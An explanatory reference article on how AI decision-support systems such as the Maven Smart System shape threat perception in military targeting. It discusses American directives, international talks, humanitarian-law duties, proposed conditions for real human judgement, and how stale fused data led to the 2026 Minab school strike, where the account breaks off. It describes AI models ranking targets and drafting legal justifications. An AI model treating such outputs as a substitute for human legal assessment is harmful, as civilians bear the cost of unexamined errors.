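# Human judgement in military targeting when AI decision-support systems shape threat perception

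## What AI decision-support systems do in military targeting

A decision-support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to the person making a decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for example to work out how far an aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel. Newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from many examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Several militaries now use these newer systems in targeting, the work of finding people, objects and places to attack and choosing the means of attack.

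Governments, militaries and the Red Cross say that a human being must exercise judgement over the use of force. A person using a decision-support system still gives the final approval, which seems to meet this requirement easily, but by then software may have selected, labelled, ranked and summarised most of what that person knows about the target. This shapes threat perception, which is what a person or staff takes to be present, hostile and urgent before deciding how to respond. Can someone whose view of the threat comes largely from software still exercise the judgement that the rules require?

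### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI. Some classifications include landmines, as Blanchard and Bruun point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025).

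In practice, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something stops it. The same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Precautions for autonomous weapons have therefore focused on ways to halt the weapon and on limits that people set in advance, such as the type of target, the area and the duration. Blanchard and Bruun argue that for decision support, the precaution that matters is users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

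Some equipment can count as decision support in one mode but not in another. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category depends on how a force configures and commands it. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, used a different test at a panel in The Hague in February 2023. Woodcock records in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* that she asked whether the software can carry its output through to physical action, whatever role a human has in between. On that test, a Patriot battery would seem to fall outside decision support in both modes, since the system is linked to the launcher in each.

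### The targeting cycle: a vehicle near a depot

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding and identifying a possible target to approving, striking and assessing it. National doctrines divide it differently, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: setting the goals, identifying targets and matching weapons to them, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. The phases overlap and loop back. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the work. By the time an officer approves a strike, other people, and now software, have largely completed the process.

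In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to cut the enemy's supply of shells. People set this goal, and Blanchard and Bruun judge that meaningful AI support at this stage of targeting is still more aspiration than practice. A drone then films a vehicle that stops at dusk near a depot.

In a step called detection, an image-recognition model trained on labelled pictures marks a patch of the video as a vehicle. Other software then searches for records that might concern the same vehicle. It finds a satellite image from that morning, a radio signal from the same road and a month-old report of a similar vehicle at another depot, and merges them into one entry on a map. If one of the matches is wrong, part of the vehicle's recorded history will be about something else.

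The system then classifies the object. For example, it might change the label "vehicle" to "military truck", based mainly on its shape, and then to "ammunition resupply", based on its location and resemblance to earlier cases. The last label is an inference about what the driver is doing, but it may look just like the other two on the screen.

An analyst or a system can now nominate the vehicle. A nomination is a proposal to treat a person, object or place as a target. Israel's Lavender and Gospel are the best-known systems reported to produce nominations. Software can rank the nominated vehicle against others by its value to the commander's goal and by how soon it is likely to leave. It can compare the available weapons by range, effect and expected damage to the surroundings, and suggest one. A language model can draft the target file, with the image, the coordinates, the merged history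 and the recommendation. An officer reads the file and approves or refuses. If the officer approves, software can track the vehicle until the strike and afterwards compare images to estimate the damage.

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these contributions into three types. Some systems describe what the data contain, some predict what will happen, and some prescribe an action. A single product can do all three. A force may also spread the steps over several connected systems, each taking the previous one's output as input.

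### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, is the US military's main AI-enabled intelligence and targeting platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Department of Defense set up in April 2017 to automate part of the work of watching drone video, because there was too much for human analysts to watch. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video by 2019. Watching it all once would take 2,000 analysts a full year, at 2,000 working hours each. In a public demonstration described in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things,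 so software should direct them to what deserves a look.

Thousands of people labelled and sorted the images used to train the first models, and by the end of 2017 intelligence units were using Maven against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Google took part at first but let its contract lapse in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main supplier. Around 2022 the Pentagon began to divide the programme between its digital and AI office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles maps and imagery. In May 2024 Palantir received a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered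 officials to make the system a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September.

Maven began as a tool for marking objects in video and became a platform for planning strikes. It now merges satellite images, drone video, radar and infrared data, location tags, intercepted signals and written intelligence reports. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites Pentagon officials who say the military uses it to process about 6 million pages of text a day. Maven shows the results on a shared map. In the version Nadibaidze and colleagues describe, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure.

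Stanley's demonstration covered most of the cycle on one screen. A few mouse clicks turned an object on the map into a "detection", which then moved into a workflow. The software proposed courses of action and helped to identify the best means of attack, and the user moved on to act. Military Times reports that Maven also generated strike packages and that, as of March 2026, it used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic as the supplier by September.

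It is harder to establish how much these outputs influence real strikes, because public knowledge of Maven comes mostly from demonstrations, official statements and anonymous sources. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that people checked its recommendations and made the decisions. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war with Iran, though Stanley's video made it easy to think so. The official saw a large difference between a platform that suggests targets for humans to review and one on which a force does its targeting, and thought that program-of-record status could in theory lead from the first to the second. The Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about how Maven is used, citing operational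 security.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many of those users have nothing to do with strikes, because the system also serves logistics, readiness and budgeting. NATO acquired it for its military headquarters in March 2025. Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million in November 2026. The Polish defence minister's list of its uses, quoted in Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026), includes targeting and identifying threats. Germany and France have so far declined it for their own forces.

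Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to Stanley in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This is no doubt a relief, as he suggests, for decision-makers who had to consult them all. But when the data is merged on one display, software may have already resolved disagreements that an officer might have noticed on separate screens. Maven's users can switch individual types of data on and off, so they can still make some comparisons if they have time and suspect a problem.

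Using software to relieve tired analysts makes sense only if the software identifies objects accurately enough, and the published evidence conflicts. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency claimed in 2024 that its models matched or beat people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. But according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published the same year, and that Military Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The two claims may refer to different models and conditions, and neither establishes how well the 2026 system performs.

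Ukraine, like the United States, uses decision-support systems in targeting. Delta gives commanders a live map of the battlefield, GIS Arta shares enemy positions, and Kropyva passes a target's coordinates from a scout's tablet to the nearest artillery battery. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that some of these systems may be conventional software with little or no AI.

### How a system narrows a choice without making it

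A person who approves a strike chooses from the information and options presented to them. Software can narrow that choice through what it shows, how it labels what it shows, and which options it offers, even when the person makes the final decision.

Staff cannot look at everything, so the information has to be filtered. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a system that prioritises targets and so influences which ones the user sees and concentrates on. Suppose that the drone near the depot also filmed two people loading sacks of grain onto the vehicle. If the model has learned to mark only vehicles and weapons, it draws no box around the sacks, and the drafted file omits them. The reviewer therefore cannot consider the grain and has no reason to suspect that anything was left out.

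The names a system gives to objects can subtly influence how people judge them. At the panel in The Hague, Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross called a system's output a technical proxy. Software that detects the shape of a tank, or a person carrying a weapon, has not assessed whether an attack at that moment would be lawful. A label can obscure the difference between detection and legal judgement. If a vehicle is labelled "ammunition resupply" instead of "vehicle", readers see a military purpose before they have asked what kind of vehicle it is. A yellow box has a similar effect, because the viewer sees the object and the suggestion that it is a target at the same time.

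Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies how soldiers work with machines, told the panel that an interface can present only the highest-scoring action or several actions with the arguments for and against each. He thought the longer list helps users stay critical and catch mistakes. But even a longer list can leave out options. Software that matches targets to weapons will list artillery, a drone or an aircraft, but not "watch until morning" or "send a patrol to look" unless a designer included them. The officer can still think of those options if there is time.

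Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, considered suggested actions the greater danger, because people later in the process can catch a false detection in a satellite image but have less room to intervene when a machine selects actions. However, they can catch a false detection only because it appears on a screen, and when the software misses an object, they have no detection to check. A wrong label can also carry over into the ranking, the choice of weapon and the drafted file, and a reader who finds it in all three may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

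Human staffs do all of this as well. A commander who reads an intelligence officer's brief gets a selection of the facts, in the officer's words, with the officer's options at the end. Pavlin reminded the panel that people also bring their own biases. Commanders have therefore never had an unfiltered view, but they can ask the officer why the brief mentions ammunition and how sure she is. With many machine-learning models, users cannot get a usable explanation of how the model reached an output, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that these models fail in ways that users can hardly predict or even notice. One model may also serve many headquarters at once and repeat the same mistake in each, whereas different officers would probably make different mistakes.

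## What the rules ask of the person who decides

Two sets of rules apply to an officer who approves a strike. The first consists of government policies and declarations about human judgement over weapons and military AI, most of which are not binding under international law. The most detailed policies concern weapons, so software that only recommends a target can fall outside them. The second is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which is binding and much older. It sets out what people must find out and weigh before they attack, and it applies whatever software the staff used.

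### The American directive

The best-known policy is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), took effect in January 2023. According to the unofficial full text in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the phrase that later debate has focused on. People who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to the Pentagon announcement that ASDNews reposted as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

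The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, but it may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them by priority. The directive therefore applies to a missile battery whose own computer does these things. It expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A Maven workstation in a headquarters also finds, points out and ranks targets, but it does not fire weapons.

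A lawyer could argue that the directive still covers Maven, because the Pentagon's general definition of a weapon system includes the related equipment and services that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. This argument seems weak for a howitzer, which works without Maven, but it would be more plausible if the software sent targets straight to the launcher. The directive also does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in American drone strikes, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

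The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement varies with factors such as the environment, the weapon's function, the time available and how the weapon might fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject reports a further American explanation that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon, but does require broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. Decision-support systems inform those decisions, even though the directive does not cover such systems.

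Officials often simplify the policy. A defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve before force is used. But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 update, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The update left the core of the directive unchanged. The official's description is stricter than the directive because it requires approval every time, but it is also weaker because a person can approve without exercising any judgement.

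In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, although the Pentagon may have issued one without making it public.

The same memorandum removed some American rules that did apply to decision support. It rescinded a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and its attached guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. Trump's memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable as a general policy, but has no specific rule on casualty estimates. It calls for a new policy on AI in national security systems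 and for testing methods, so equivalent rules may return.

American targeting doctrine is also changing. The Pentagon revised its joint targeting publication in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which "a human initiates actions", with systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The chapter is a forecast and authorises no particular system. But monitoring an action is a different task from approving it, because a monitored action goes ahead if the officer does nothing.

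Congress may define "appropriate levels of human judgment" itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill under which human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The system would have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. Such records would also be useful for decision support, because a reviewer or investigator could trace a nomination back to its inputs. A Senate panel had approved the bill by July 2026, but that did not make it law.

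The Pentagon also has AI principles that cover more than weapons. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of "responsible AI", including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a review by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she said the department has signalled that its staff should follow the tenets, but a memo does not have the standing of a department instruction. Her office surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Officials on four of the projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

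### What states have agreed between themselves

The longest-running international talks concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether it would be binding.

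The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a measure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible.

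Even a binding treaty from these talks would probably do little about decision support, because the talks cover only autonomous weapons. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) classifies a system that recommends an engagement as merely AI-assisted if an operator still decides whether to fire. States could write a wider instrument, but they have spent more than ten years trying to agree on the narrower one.

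After the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop IHL, again urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It also reminded them that 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly the month before. Its main recommendation to governments on decision support is that software should support human decisions in armed conflict and not displace them, so that people can still make the assessments the law requires.

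Three other sets of texts do cover decision support, but none is binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It applies to military AI in general and expressly includes systems that help leaders make decisions. Endorsing states agree to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output more than the evidence warrants.

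The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have a similarly wide scope. Governments met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Seoul document calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including measures relating to human judgement and control over the use of force. About 60 states endorsed it, but only 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña endorsed its successor, and neither the United States nor China did.

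The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2. The resolution affirms that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, from design to use. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. This makes the resolution the UN text that best fits decision support. But it sets no standard for the person who approves a strike, and it does not bind states.

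The more detailed these texts are, the less they tend to cover. Directive 3000.09 sets specific duties for a limited class of equipment, while the declarations cover nearly all military AI in language that almost any practice could satisfy. Just Security's article points out the resulting gap for "agentic" systems, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear which of the Pentagon's categories, if any, they belong in.

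### Judgement, control and oversight

Governments also disagree about which human quality to require. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists several of their wordings. The United States uses "judgment". A British defence ministry publication of November 2024 uses "appropriate human oversight", while the wider British policy uses "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. Drafts from the Geneva talks in 2024 and 2025 combined two of these terms in "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

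Control, oversight and judgement overlap, and officials often use the words interchangeably, but each requires something different of the person who decides. Control is power over what a system does, such as starting, limiting or stopping it. Oversight is watching the system and stepping in when something goes wrong. Judgement is the person's own reasoning about whether to use force.

With an autonomous weapon, control is usually harder to ensure than judgement, because a commander can think carefully about a launch and then have no way to call the weapon back. With decision support, judgement is harder to ensure. An officer who reads a drafted target file has complete control, since no strike happens without a click, but may never have considered whether the driver of the vehicle in the file is a soldier, even after watching the screen all day. That officer would still satisfy a rule written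 in terms of control.

"Judgement" is therefore the better word for decision support, but a requirement for judgement is harder to enforce. Engineers can test whether a stop button works, but a log of approvals shows only when the officer clicked and perhaps how long the file was open, not what the officer thought about. Telling good judgement from a reflex requires an account of what the officer was supposed to judge, which IHL provides.

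### What the law requires the decider to assess

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel never joined it, but they accept its core principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds all states. The treaty's precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so they can bind the analyst who prepares the target file as well as the officer who signs it.

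Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Software had labelled the vehicle near the depot "ammunition resupply", although two people had loaded grain onto it. An army ammunition truck passes the first test because of its nature. A farmer's truck can pass because of its use if it is taking shells to a gun battery, and perhaps also if it is taking grain to an army kitchen. If the grain is for a village, the truck fails the test. These trucks may all look the same from above, so the officer needs to know the cargo and the destination. The second test depends on the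 wider situation. An abandoned truck that the army cannot recover may be plainly military, but destroying it would achieve nothing.

If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the treaty requires the attacker to treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. Britain declared when it joined that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after the assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The Pentagon long maintained that the law contained no such presumption, but its Law of War Manual, revised in 2023, now directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

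The presumption matters a great deal for software because it makes missing information a reason not to attack. A target file usually assembles the evidence for a nomination, but to apply the presumption, the officer also has to know what nobody looked for and what the system detected that did not fit the nomination.

Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a lawful target is forbidden if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If the target is an ammunition truck, software can help with part of this judgement by estimating how much the truck holds and how many people are in the houses along the road. But the law has no formula for weighing lives against ammunition, and the military advantage of destroying the truck depends on the rest of the campaign. If the enemy's depot has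 fifty other trucks, losing one may not delay the enemy at all.

Under the duty of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm and, where several targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

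The amount of checking required therefore depends on the circumstances. If the truck will stay for an hour and a second drone could look at its cargo in ten minutes, the second look is probably feasible. It may not be if the truck is about to supply guns that are firing on the officer's own troops. Better tools can also raise the requirement. An officer who can open the original video with one click has less excuse for not watching it than an officer twenty years ago who would have had to send for a tape.

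Courts assess these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The German general Lothar Rendulic had laid waste to northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because of how the situation had appeared to him. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated the standard for proportionality more objectively in its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. It referred to a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position who makes "reasonable use of the information available".

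An honest mistake does not automatically make an attack unlawful, even when the mistake begins in software. A commander who relied on a well-tested system in the conditions for which it was built, and who saw no sign of trouble, may have met the legal standard even though civilians died. A commander who had no idea of the system's error rate, or who ignored readily available contrary information, would be much harder to defend. Courts have had little occasion to decide what makes reliance on such software reasonable in the wide range of cases between these two.

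### Whether lawyers must review the software

Additional Protocol I also imposes a duty long before any attack. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers decision-support software.

On a narrow reading, the duty of legal review does not cover decision-support systems. A map display injures nobody, and if everything that informs a commander were a means of warfare, lawyers would have to review radios, weather forecasts and spreadsheets. The later decision to attack will also get its own legal scrutiny. Klonowska has argued for a broader reading under which the duty can extend to these systems. On that reading, the words "means or method" must add something to "weapon", and software that determines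 which people and objects a force considers attacking shapes how that force fights.

The broader reading has the stronger practical case, at least for systems that nominate targets, because some faults show up only across many cases. Suppose a model tends to label farm vehicles as military in harvest season. A lawyer checking one strike at a time would find each file plausible, but a review before deployment could detect the pattern in results across thousands of vehicles. The worry about spreadsheets is fair, but a state could address it by limiting reviews to software that identifies, nominates or ranks targets, or that estimates civilian harm.

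Current American practice leans the other way in at least one area, counter-drone equipment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on the subject in September 2026, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Skipping extensive review is easy to defend for a microphone that detects propeller noise. It is harder to defend for software that classifies the noise as coming from a hostile drone or not, but a rule based on whether equipment is a weapon treats both the same way.

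### Is approving a target profile a legal assessment?

Some legal scholars doubt that a person who approves a machine-made target file has made the assessment that IHL requires. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey warned on the law blog *Opinio Juris* in 2024 that decision-support systems had gone unregulated while attention went to autonomous weapons, and that faster decisions could harm civilians. Woodcock has examined how machine learning affects proportionality, which requires human judgement about values and context that a model's output cannot replace.

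The argument starts from the difference between a profile and the legal category it stands for. A profile is a set of measurable features, such as a vehicle's shape, its proximity to a depot and its presence on a road that military traffic uses. The legal category depends on what the vehicle is doing and what destroying it would achieve at the time. The software can process only features, so it leaves out anything about the situation that has no matching feature. An officer who approves the file has confirmed that the vehicle fits the profile. The officer must still determine whether it is a lawful target, and the information needed to do so may no longer be available to anyone.

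This argument is strong when the file is nearly all the officer has. An approval can still involve real judgement when the officer knows the area, opens the original video or telephones the unit watching the road, because the file is then only a starting point. Software can also supply context that tired staff would have missed, such as a clinic 80 metres away.

Commanders have always relied on work they could not check. A general in 1944 did not develop the reconnaissance photographs himself or interview the agents whose information went into an intelligence report. IHL has never required commanders to verify such work themselves. It requires them to make reasonable use of the information available, and a large armed force could not operate if each commander had to redo the staff's work. A well-tested model might even deserve more trust than a new analyst, since its developers can measure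 its error rate over thousands of cases, and few headquarters keep such statistics on their analysts.

The comparison holds well for narrow outputs that someone can check. A commander who accepts a computer's estimate of a shell's flight path relies on it much as an earlier commander relied on printed firing tables. In both cases, people have compared the predictions with where shells land. Commanders can place similar trust in image recognition for a given type of object if the force has tested it in similar terrain, weather and light.

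This holds less well for labels such as "ammunition resupply" or "hostile", partly because a force often has no reliable way to learn afterwards whether a label about purpose or conduct was right. A burnt-out truck, for example, may not show where it was going. Without that feedback, nobody can calculate an error rate, and the model loses its advantage over the new analyst.

The other reason concerns who makes the legal assessment. A commander who accepts an intelligence officer's conclusion relies on a person who had the legal categories in mind, or should have. That officer helps plan the attack, must obey the same law, and can refuse to put forward a target that seems civilian. Delegation works when at least one person makes the assessment. But if the analyst passes on a software nomination believing the commander will assess it, and the commander approves it believing the analyst already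 has, both have signed the file without asking whether the vehicle is a lawful target.

### Five conditions for real judgement

None of these texts specifies when a person using decision support has really exercised judgement, but together they imply certain conditions. The list below is this reference's own working test, which no state or court has adopted.

1. The person has independent information, meaning some evidence about the target that does not come from the system under review. The duty to verify would mean little if the officer could only compare the system's output with itself. A second summary made from the same merged record does not count. The original video might, and so might a report from someone who can see the road.

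2. The person has enough time to consider the evidence and, where feasible, to get more. What counts as enough depends on the case, as it does for "feasible" in IHL. It includes the time needed to notice that something is wrong, which is usually longer than the time needed to read a file in which everything seems right.

3. The person knows the system's limits. This follows from the training commitment in the Political Declaration and from the standard of the reasonably well-informed commander. It means knowing roughly how often the system is wrong, in what conditions it gets worse and which kinds of information it never considers. General advice to be careful with AI does not meet the condition.

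4. The person is free in practice to refuse. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack presupposes that someone can do so. Nearly every officer has this power on paper. In practice it also depends on whether refusing takes much more work than approving, and whether superiors treat a refusal as a failure to keep up.

5. Alternatives are still open when the file arrives. The law requires attackers to choose among weapons, tactics and sometimes targets with civilian harm in mind, and American policy refers to decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. If the aircraft is already on its way and the file contains a single option, the officer can only accept or reject what others have chosen.

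The conditions are matters of degree, and a process can meet some but not others. An officer might have a whole afternoon and full authority to refuse, but nothing to read except the system's own summary. Failing a condition does not necessarily mean breaking the law. A platoon commander under fire may have only a few seconds and one option, and still make a lawful decision to shoot. The case is different when a headquarters plans a strike hours ahead and its officers lack time or information because of how it chose to organise the work.

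## How old or wrong data enter the threat picture

The first of the five conditions is independent information, which an officer can lack even when a system draws on many sources. Maven merges more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. An officer who sees a label on Maven's map may assume that many of those inputs support it, when it comes from a single record that nobody has checked for ten years.

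### How many records become one label

Data fusion merges records from different sources into one description of an object. Products differ, but the software usually starts by converting each record into a common form, with a position, a time and a description. It then matches records that concern the same object. It compares times, routes and appearance for a moving truck, but relies mostly on location for a building, so records from inside the same boundary tend to end up in the same entry. Next it chooses one value for each field, for instance by taking the newest record or the one from the most trusted source. Finally it puts a symbol on the map with a name and a label.

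Merging data from different sources can hide how old some of it is. An entry for a warehouse might combine coordinates from last week's satellite pass with the description "ammunition store" from 2014. If the screen shows only when the entry last changed, the officer sees last week's date. The officer needs to know when somebody last confirmed that the warehouse held ammunition, and the database may have no field for that.

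A label that was right at the start can become wrong when the site's use changes. Suppose that 1 percent of a country's military sites change use each year. A label that an analyst confirmed a year ago would look the same on the map as one confirmed ten years ago, but the first would have about a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong and the second about a 1 in 10 chance.

The origin of the information can disappear too. Three reports that a building is military are much stronger evidence if three people observed it separately than if two of the reports copied the first. An entry that lists "three sources" does not show which happened. Suppose an officer begins with even odds, and such a report is four times as likely when the building is military as when it is not. Three separate reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, which gives a probability of about 98 percent. If all three reports go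 back to one observation, the odds rise only to 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

When the software settles on one value, it hides disagreement between sources. If two old records describe a barracks and a recent one describes a school, a rule that follows the majority keeps "barracks". A rule that prefers the newest record would get this case right, but it would also let one careless report overwrite ten years of good ones. A careful analyst would describe the conflict in the file, but a one-word label on a map cannot show it.

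Designers can let reviewers open the original records behind a merged label with one click, and software could in principle compare the records' dates faster than any person. But a stale label doesn't look unusual, so it gives the reviewer no reason to open them. Opening every record behind every symbol would take up most of the time that the software saves. Asking a colleague will not help if the colleague's screen takes its labels from the same database.

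### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. American records listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

The listing had once been accurate, because the building used to lie inside an IRGC naval compound. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the building from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. UN investigators say the school had operated since 2016. Commercial images suggest that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, the Los Angeles Times reports, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school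 also had a website and was active on social media.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database of potential targets and gives each one a "basic encyclopedia" entry, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on CNN reporting. The agency's data on the Minab site remained out of date, although some analysts had noticed the changes. One of them noted modifications to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that the building had become a school by the time the analyst flagged the changes. It is less clear whether the analyst's remarks identified it as a school.

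Some warnings were more general. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated calls to re-verify old intelligence before the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Such a warning is easy to lose when software merges data, because it concerns a whole body of records and may not appear in any single entry. An officer could have heard that some Iranian data were old and still been unable to tell from the map which labels to doubt.

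In the last days of February, planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The IRGC's navy was a high priority. Staff fed the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times account of the preliminary inquiry, quoted by FlowingData. Confidence in the military label stayed high as the target passed through human review, according to the New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings.

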